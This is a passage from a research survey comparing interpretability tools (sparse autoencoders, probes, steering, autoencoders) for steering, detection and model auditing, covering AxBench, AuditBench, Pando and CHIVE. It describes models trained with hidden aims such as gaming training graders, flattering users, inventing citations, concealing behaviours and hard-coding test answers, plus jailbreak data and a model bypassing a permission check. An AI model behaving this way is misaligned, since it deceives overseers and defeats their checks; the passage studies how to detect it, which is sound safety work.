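The simplest method that uses activations is difference-in-means. It is the common way to find a steering direction from two contrasting sets of texts, here the positives and the negatives. It also detects the concept by measuring how far an activation points along that direction. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, also uses one direction, but trains it jointly to detect the concept and to make the positive answers more likely. LoRA and LoReFT are finetuning methods that train a small number of added parameters. For prompting,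 another language model writes an instruction for Gemma to include the concept.

The table gives averages over layers. "SAE" uses the entry the concept came from, and "SAE, chosen with labels" uses whichever entry best separates the training examples.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Steering wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 94.5% |
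| LoReFT | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 | – |
| SAE, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 43.0% |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested | not tested | – |

Difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 effectively tied for first in detection. But a classifier that only counts words came close to them, so doing well on the detection test doesn't require much understanding of the model. Also, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector could get part of its score by telling the two models' writing apart. The hard negatives limit that shortcut because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

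Using labels to choose the SAE entry raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without changing the SAE, so much of the original deficit came from using the wrong entry for the concept or from a wrong description. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the SAEs' results. Better detection didn't improve steering, though. The gap between detection and steering is even clearer for the linear probe, which had nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores.

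Prompting scored about 0.36 higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while SAE steering scored nearly the same on both. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones follow instructions better, so the gap between the two methods may well be wider now. The prompting score seems fairly repeatable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the baseline on the 9B model with its own prompts and got 1.079.

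### Replies on behalf of SAEs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of entries. Entries are usually described by the texts that activate them, but an entry that responds to a word need not make the model output that word. Strongly amplifying a Gemma entry that responds to "primary" made the model output "school school school", as if the previous word were "primary". Amplifying another entry, which promotes "hair", produced sensible sentences about a girl's hair.

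To find entries of the second kind, they compute an output score. They use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that the entry's direction most favours, amplify the entry on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens:

P = (1 − r/V) × p and output score = P(after) − P(before),

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. They then repeated AxBench's steering test on the 9B model, leaving out entries with low output scores.

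| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but only part of it came from the filter. They reran the evaluation with different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the SAE scores rose before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. The filter also removes the concepts attached to weak entries, so the filtered SAE can't be used to steer towards them, while the other methods' scores still cover all the concepts. A fairer test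 would have rerun every method on the remaining concepts with the same judge. The paper's claim that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best activation-based method's score at layer 20 is also slightly off, because that figure matches a comparison with LoRA. Compared with ReFT-r1, the figure is 87%.

*Steering LLMs?* instead replaces the descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An entry is labeled with a tag if it tends to be active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. The pipeline also applies a lenient version of Arad and colleagues' filter and keeps the 50 best matches on each site. With these labels, SAE steering on the 9B model came close to the LoRA score from AxBench.

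On the concept part of the score, the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting, which is good evidence that the new labels describe what the entries do. The overall ranking is less clear because the LoRA score comes from the old concepts. Prompting improved on the new concepts, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than a machine-written description, and LoRA might have improved too if it had been rerun. *Steering LLMs?* also presents tuning the strength for each entry as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they tuned it for every concept. The SAEs still scored below prompting, although the paper's subtitle says that they "can outperform simple baselines".

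Better descriptions may not be enough to find the best entries for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared SAEBench's interpretability score with AxBench's steering score. The rank correlation was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs. They then selected entries by how much amplifying them changes

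C = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k most likely next tokens),

which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over those tokens. This takes no account of which tokens they are, yet it improved steering by 52.5% on average over the output score. Among the entries selected this way, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Because they tried several groups of entries and kept the best group for each SAE, the size of the improvement may be somewhat optimistic.

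SAEs do not outperform prompting in any of these replies, but other activation methods have since made progress. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to mimic the effect of a prompt, and beats both prompting and several kinds of LoRA at layer 20 of both Gemma models. It beats prompting because its answers include the concept more fully, but on the 2B model they are also noticeably less relevant. AxBench's conclusion that prompting beats every steering method therefore no longer holds in all its settings, although the new method needs to know the concept in advance.

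Sparse features can also help in a narrower comparison. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers text towards six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills used in education. Optimising sparse features scored higher under AxBench's scoring than optimising ordinary activations in the same way at five of the six levels, though some differences were tiny, such as 1.399 against 1.389.

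### Probing with poor data

A trained probe is hard to beat when it has plenty of clean data. SAEs might have an advantage when the data are scarce or misleading, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful SAE features is less able to learn spurious patterns in the training set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, which SAEBench's larger probing suite later reused. The questions included whether a headline made the front page and whether one sentence follows from another.

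They select entries for their SAE probes the same way as in SAEBench's sparse probing, but use 16 or 128 of them. The baselines are five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. The researchers choose each classifier's setting from ten options.

With so many classifiers and SAEs, it is easy to compare them unfairly by accident. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data, which a researcher can use to choose a method, and 0.89 on the final test, while an SAE probe scores 0.88 on validation and 0.91 on the test. Comparing the test scores makes the SAE probe look 0.02 better, but a researcher who has to choose before seeing them would pick logistic regression and get 0.89. The more SAE probes there are, the more likely it is that one of them will get the highest test score by luck.

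Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitate that choice, in what they call the "quiver of arrows" approach. For every dataset, they pick the method with the best validation score, first from the ordinary classifiers alone and then from the same classifiers plus the SAE probes. They then compare the test scores of the two picks. This is also fair to a specialised tool, because an SAE probe that was worse on most datasets would still raise the average test score if the validation scores showed when to use it.

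With enough balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the data worse in four ways:

- For scarce data, they reduced the training set to as few as two examples.
- For class imbalance, they varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
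- For covariate shift, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them.

Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any level of scarcity or imbalance, even though the procedure sometimes chose them for as many as 40 datasets. For noisy labels and covariate shift, Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe chosen in advance, because validation data with wrong labels or without the shift don't reliably predict test performance. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse under covariate shift.

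One failure under covariate shift occurred because an SAE entry responded to a phrase only in English. The task was to recognise sentences that contain the phrase "living room". Used alone, the entry scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the test sentences were in French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but did not indicate that the entry would miss the French phrase.

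The results for SAE probes also depended on the choice of baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use the whole text by taking each SAE feature's highest activation on any token. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues on 60 datasets, such probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, with learned weights for each token. The team's blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared during the project after a serious search for a better baseline.

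### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a single safety task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on the 9B Gemma model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts meant to get past a model's safeguards. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks, and included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

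A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and more than 0.999 on the new kinds of request. Probes that used one SAE entry couldn't fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 entries handled familiar requests but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new requests than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. This loss can't be due to choosing too few entries, because the probe used the whole reconstruction.

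The baseline was so good that an SAE could not have beaten it. Smith and colleagues would have found a close result encouraging, but the experiment still can't show how SAEs would compare on a task where linear probes perform poorly. It also doesn't explain why the SAEs fell short. They may have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many things that no short list of entries can capture.

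The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this experiment, AxBench, the results from Kantamneni and colleagues, and other failed applications. They kept SAEs as one of their tools, mainly for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Whether the tests are fair to SAEs

The most obvious objection is that probes, finetuning and difference-in-means learn from labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE is trained without labels or a target concept. Labels do explain some of the gap, as the jump in AxBench's detection score shows. But labels are often cheap when the concept is already known. By Wu and colleagues' figures, generating 144 examples costs less than one cent. Training an SAE costs far more, although the same SAE can then be used for any number of concepts.

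Linear probes can also fail when features appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) constructs a small case with more features than dimensions. The training data combine features 1 and 2, and features 2 and 3, while the test combines features 1 and 3 for the first time. Linear probes and SAEs both fail. Sparse coding, which searches for a few features that explain each activation instead of using a trained encoder, recovers all three. This suggests that the SAE's encoder may be part of the problem, but this is a toy example, and the paper does not show that sparse coding works better on a language model.

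Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that even a perfect SAE might fail its test. The test assumes that a classifier generalises better if it uses only a few concepts, which could be false even if the SAE has found the right concepts. A fairer use, in his view, would let people read the descriptions of the SAE's entries and decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He and his colleagues had earlier used this approach to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, which makes the result less impressive.

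A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, since people care about recognising harmful intent. They added that if SAEs were as good as researchers had hoped, tasks where they outperform the baselines should be easier to find. Marks agreed that strong baselines should lower expectations, but for interpretability in general rather than just for SAEs. He doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability method if someone uses it only as a classifier and never examines its direction.

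Another commenter pointed out that the tests use a human definition of harm, and the model's concept may be slightly different. A probe trained on human labels will find the human concept, while a good SAE should find the model's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would then be a better test than predicting how people label it. This seems a good suggestion for anyone who wants to understand the model, though a company that wants to block harmful requests needs the human definition.

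*Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs do worse than simple baselines at detecting known concepts and steering towards them, but argues that they are better suited to suggesting hypotheses about unknown ones. The experiments above give this some support. Smith and colleagues used an SAE entry for question marks to find that only their harmless training requests contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. They corrected the data before training the linear probe, so part of the probe's success may be due to the SAE.

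Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. Using one SAE entry, they noticed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end with a full stop. Another entry seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammar judgements, but its output often conflicted with the official labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the official label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a classifier using only that entry did considerably better than logistic regression, presumably because the classifier was too simple to learn the errors in the training labels.

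Logistic regression could also reveal both problems. For the full stops, the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. But they tried this only after finding the problem with the SAE, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have found it otherwise. A fair test of discovery would compare what two separate teams find in the same faulty dataset, one using an SAE and the other using only the simple tools.

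## Experiments on whether a tool helps an investigator

An experiment like that would measure uplift, the difference that a tool makes to the person or AI system using it:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

If investigators find a fault in 60% of attempts with an SAE and in 50% without one, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Both groups need the same time and the same other information, since otherwise the difference may have other causes. Uplift can be negative, because reading a tool's output takes time and can mislead the investigator.

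In some of these experiments, the investigator has to find a behaviour that researchers planted in a model. Others measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input changed. For example, a good explanation of how GPT-2 small handles the store sentence should let a reader predict that mentioning Mary again will cause more mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a task like this in 2017.

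### Studies with people

Feature visualisation generates an image that activates one unit of an image classifier as strongly as possible. Users hope the image isolates what the unit responds to, such as a dog's eye rather than its whole face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online. Most participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

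People chose correctly 68% of the time with the generated images and 60% of the time with no reference images. But the alternatives, which included ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit, gave 66% to 67%. People apparently benefited from seeing examples of any kind, and the method that generated the images added very little.

In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help people debug a model. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, that makes the model give a wrong answer. They tested whether images from seven synthesis methods helped people identify the triggers. They also ran 16 attribution methods on images containing a trigger, but the methods often failed to mark it.

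In a blind auditing game, one team of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it. Anthropic held one in 2025 with a language model whose hidden aim was to get high scores from the automatic graders used in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams searching for the aim found it. SAEs were among the tools, but four teams are too few to show how much any one tool helped, and a team that has learned the answer can't be tested again on the same model.

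Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps. Researchers can have these agents start afresh as often as they like. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. However, it had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on other models.

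### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, two models were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing it, and one model in each pair is less likely to disclose it.

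The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can chat with the target model and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists up to ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this experiment 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the target continues raw text without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the target's reply. In the scaffolded version of each tool, a second language model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. White-box tools read or change the target's activations.

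| Tool added to chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

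The other four white-box tools are SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and a second kind of steering. On average, all five white-box tools together raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the less reluctant models that had learned from documents. They made almost no difference on the less reluctant models that had learned from conversations, and lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the more reluctant models. Averaged over all 56 models, their effect was almost exactly zero. Since steering towards honesty did so badly, the other four tools must have added about 3 points on average.

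SAEs did help a lot with one behaviour, arguing against AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified it in only 1 of 16 runs. The SAE's entries about AI governance and criticism of government prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. An experiment that compared SAEs only with chat would have made them look like an excellent choice.

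### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the investigator, by applying each tool to a model and having a language model judge whether the output contained information that would identify the hidden behaviour. They found that tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator, and called this the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that investigators don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. For behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in models trained on documents, the plain tool led to the right answer only about 15% of the time. Both versions used the same technique, so most of the improvement must have come from how much the investigator used it and how varied the inputs were.

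Tools can also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

In other runs the investigator saw good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave the right answers only for the known test cases. The SAE's output included a closely related entry about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating. A judge who knows the answer can easily see that such an entry is relevant, so tests without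 an investigator probably make tools look more useful than they are.

A stronger investigator might close some of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools with an agent, since that is closer to how auditors would use them.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to discover that a model rejects loan applications because of the applicant's postcode. If the model would have given the same reason when asked, the auditor didn't need the SAE. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. A white-box tool may seem to help when it only reveals information that ordinary questioning would also have produced.

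They also prove a limit on the real gain. Let D be the model's answers that the investigator has already seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc\* is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The last term, I, is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reveals about the new answer to someone who already has everything else. A gain of 5 points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of this information (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

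That is very little, since the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely given everything else, and the tool points to the right one 55% of the time. Accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the tool supplies

ln 2 + 0.55 ln 0.55 + 0.45 ln 0.45 ≈ 0.005 nats,

almost exactly the minimum. The limit therefore rules out few gains in practice unless the tool adds no information at all, in which case the gain must be zero. The lower limit of zero holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. The investigators in AuditBench often failed to do so.

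To control what questioning can reveal, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four fields. One model might, for example, approve cars with more than 200 horsepower unless they are red. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third learned to give only their decision, and a third learned to give confident reasons that cite fields their trees don't use.

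The investigator, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one more piece of information about the same inputs. It writes down a likely rule, which GPT-4.1 uses to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The researchers get the model's own reasons by making the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". The table gives the percentage of the 90 answers predicted correctly.

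| Added to the ten answers | No explanations | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE entries | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP, the modified gradient method that did well on MIB, and the plain gradient add about 3 to 5 points over the ten answers alone when explanations are absent or misleading. Both also help when explanations are true, and RelP's gain is largest there, at 6.4 points. But asking the model gives a gain of 8.8 points, so an auditor who could ask would have no reason to choose RelP. A study that left out this comparison would have reported RelP's largest gain without showing that auditors need RelP least on those models.

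The gradient methods mainly help find the right fields. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the fields in the investigator's rule matched those in the true rule. On models without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. Predicting a decision also requires the cut-off values, such as 200 horsepower, and the gradients helped less with those. For rules with four fields, no method predicted more than 61% of the decisions.

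To learn why the other tools failed, the researchers examined the importance scores that each tool gave to the fields in 80 car-buying models. For RelP, the identity of the field explained only 3% of the variation in scores, and whether the field was in the hidden rule explained another 56%. For the logit lens, the figures were 47% and 2%. The logit lens tends to give the same fields high scores across models, whether or not the rule uses them. It shows what the input is about, which the investigator can already read, rather than how the model decides. Scores from SAE entries distinguished fields in the rule from other fields no better than chance.

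GPT-5.1 could have gained nearly as much from making better use of the ten answers as it did from gradients. A simple program with no access to the models' activations or gradients scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with misleading ones. It knew the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten answers. Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. Claude Code gained only 1 to 2 points over RelP and found no new source of information.

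The planted models themselves may have affected the results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the released Pando models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. In one example, a released model that had learned only to answer yes or no gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, and auditing it went worse than auditing a version retrained on the same rule. The condition without explanations may therefore be partly a side effect of the training, and better-preserved models might be easier to question. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability, so damage to the models may also have contributed to the logit lens's poor result.

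### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoid planted behaviours altogether. Their program, CHIVE, looks for odd things that ordinary models do in response to mostly real user prompts:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts.
2. A language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour occurs each time.
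4. Another language model judges whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code that included a function randomNum with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

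Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, without assuming that the investigator's explanations are correct. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less. The false claims are fairly plausible because each describes an edit that the investigator thought worth trying.

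A second language model, the predictor, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In the test conditions, it can also query a tool up to five times. The tools are activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs, all of which helped in earlier auditing games. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would give 0.5.

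| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target. Karvonen and colleagues tried different numbers of queries, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the set-up for each tool, but none of this helped. Unfamiliarity with the tools is unlikely to explain the result, since Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles. Barez and colleagues describe it as an open challenge to get clear gains from such tools for AI investigators.

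The predictors did pay attention to the tools. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Two cases from earlier runs illustrate this. In one, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether adding a requirement to answer "in natural language" would change the recommendation. It correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25, because the autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. In the other, a user asked what goals streamers set, without naming anyone, and Gemma looked up the goals of a streamer called xqc. It had copied the name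 from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The predictor wrongly lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had generated the name itself as an example.

A claim in CHIVE links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both, but these were already in the conversation given to the predictor, which needed evidence of a causal link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated this link for only three of the 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones, and adding them to the predictions made from the conversation alone raised the score by only 0.001.

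These results fit the analysis of Pando, where the logit lens and SAEs reflected the subject of the input, while gradients reflected the decision. Gradient methods, which CHIVE didn't include, would be an obvious next test but may not be a fair addition. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that can intervene is partly running the experiment whose result it has to predict. A gradient estimates the effect of a small change to the input, so a predictor that uses gradients comes close to doing the same.

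### What this means for safety assessments

Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its tests of new models. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues argue that their results neither validate nor refute this use.

Interpretability tools might work better in audits for system cards than in CHIVE, for several reasons. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. System cards deal with more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. System cards also often make claims about what a model knew or believed, while CHIVE tests what the model would have done with a different prompt. And auditors can concentrate on the few cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, while CHIVE measures how much the tools help on average.

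Claims about a model's beliefs often imply a prediction about its behavior. Suppose a model got around a permission check, and a tool's output suggests that the model considered this legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have done it had it considered it illegitimate. CHIVE tests this kind of claim. System cards rarely report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. This seems right, although the most worrying claims are often those for which nobody can design a clean experiment.

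A common defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for auditors to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, such as a reply in Russian to an English prompt. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The sample is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced the wording. Still, if a language model can list the likely causes without a tool, the tool's main use would be to help auditors choose between them, and CHIVE found no such benefit.

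### Why earlier games found more uplift

The earlier games used model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known property. This training is usually narrow and intense, and it can leave traces of the planted topic in the model's activations even when the prompt is about something else. For example, some of these models give clues about a secret word, and an investigator can guess the word by picking a concept that is active just before the model starts to reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. This strategy doesn't work for randomNum, because the cause was in the prompt and nothing in the activations looked out of place.

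Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily the tools find a habit trained into a model. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The results still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one habit to another.

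The researchers also taught the habits to new models indirectly, by training them on the outputs of the first group. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the first group and 16.3% in the second. Habits were also often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal later training instead of adding them at the end. Most of the best results depended on comparing the model with its original version, which auditors of a real system may not have. A tool may therefore do well on one set of models with planted habits partly because of how the researchers trained them.

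However, more realistic models aren't always harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these small models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the habit in models that had kept more of their general ability. They then audited 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. All three of their white-box tools helped with the race bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without these tools, investigators did better when a model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so the elicitation confounder varied between biases within the same study.

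The baselines also became stronger. In AuditBench, the models trained on documents were the easiest targets for both white-box and black-box tools. Scaffolded text completion, a black-box tool, succeeded on up to 87% of runs with these models. An auditing game with weak questioning and an easy target can show a large uplift from a tool that better questioning would make unnecessary.

### Tests of improved tools

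In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tried to build autoencoders that are more useful to auditors. Their versions read activations from many layers and earlier positions in the text, and a short final stage of training penalises false statements. These versions did better than the standard one on most tests.

In the test closest to CHIVE, Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, a judge uses the autoencoder's description of its activations to decide whether the mark caused the error. The researchers check the judge's answer by removing the mark and running the question again. Neither the improvements to the autoencoder nor longer training raised the judge's score after the early stages. Bazzani and Mossing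 suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, better descriptions of activations won't fix the problem that CHIVE found.

Another of their tests shows that uplift depends on who is investigating. For various texts, Qwen had to work out the writer's age group, their native language or the period in which they wrote. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the autoencoder had found information that Qwen couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing don't report how Claude does with both the text and the descriptions, which an auditor with access to a strong model would need to know.

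## What counts of papers and surveys show about the research being done

Few interpretability papers test explanations on people, with estimates ranging from under 1% to 22%. Much of the difference comes from which papers the researchers counted and how they searched for them. The same choices affect estimates of how many papers propose new methods and how many evaluate existing ones.

### New methods at machine learning conferences

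Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed what papers at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, claim to do. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to keep only papers mainly about explaining models. They date the remaining 617 papers to 2023 and 2024, although one of the six conferences was ICLR 2025. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. As a check, they asked the same questions about papers from a computer vision conference (CVPR) and a language conference (ACL). The table gives the share of papers that make each claim.

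| Claim | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main contribution is a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Compares with existing methods | 74% | 65% | 64% |
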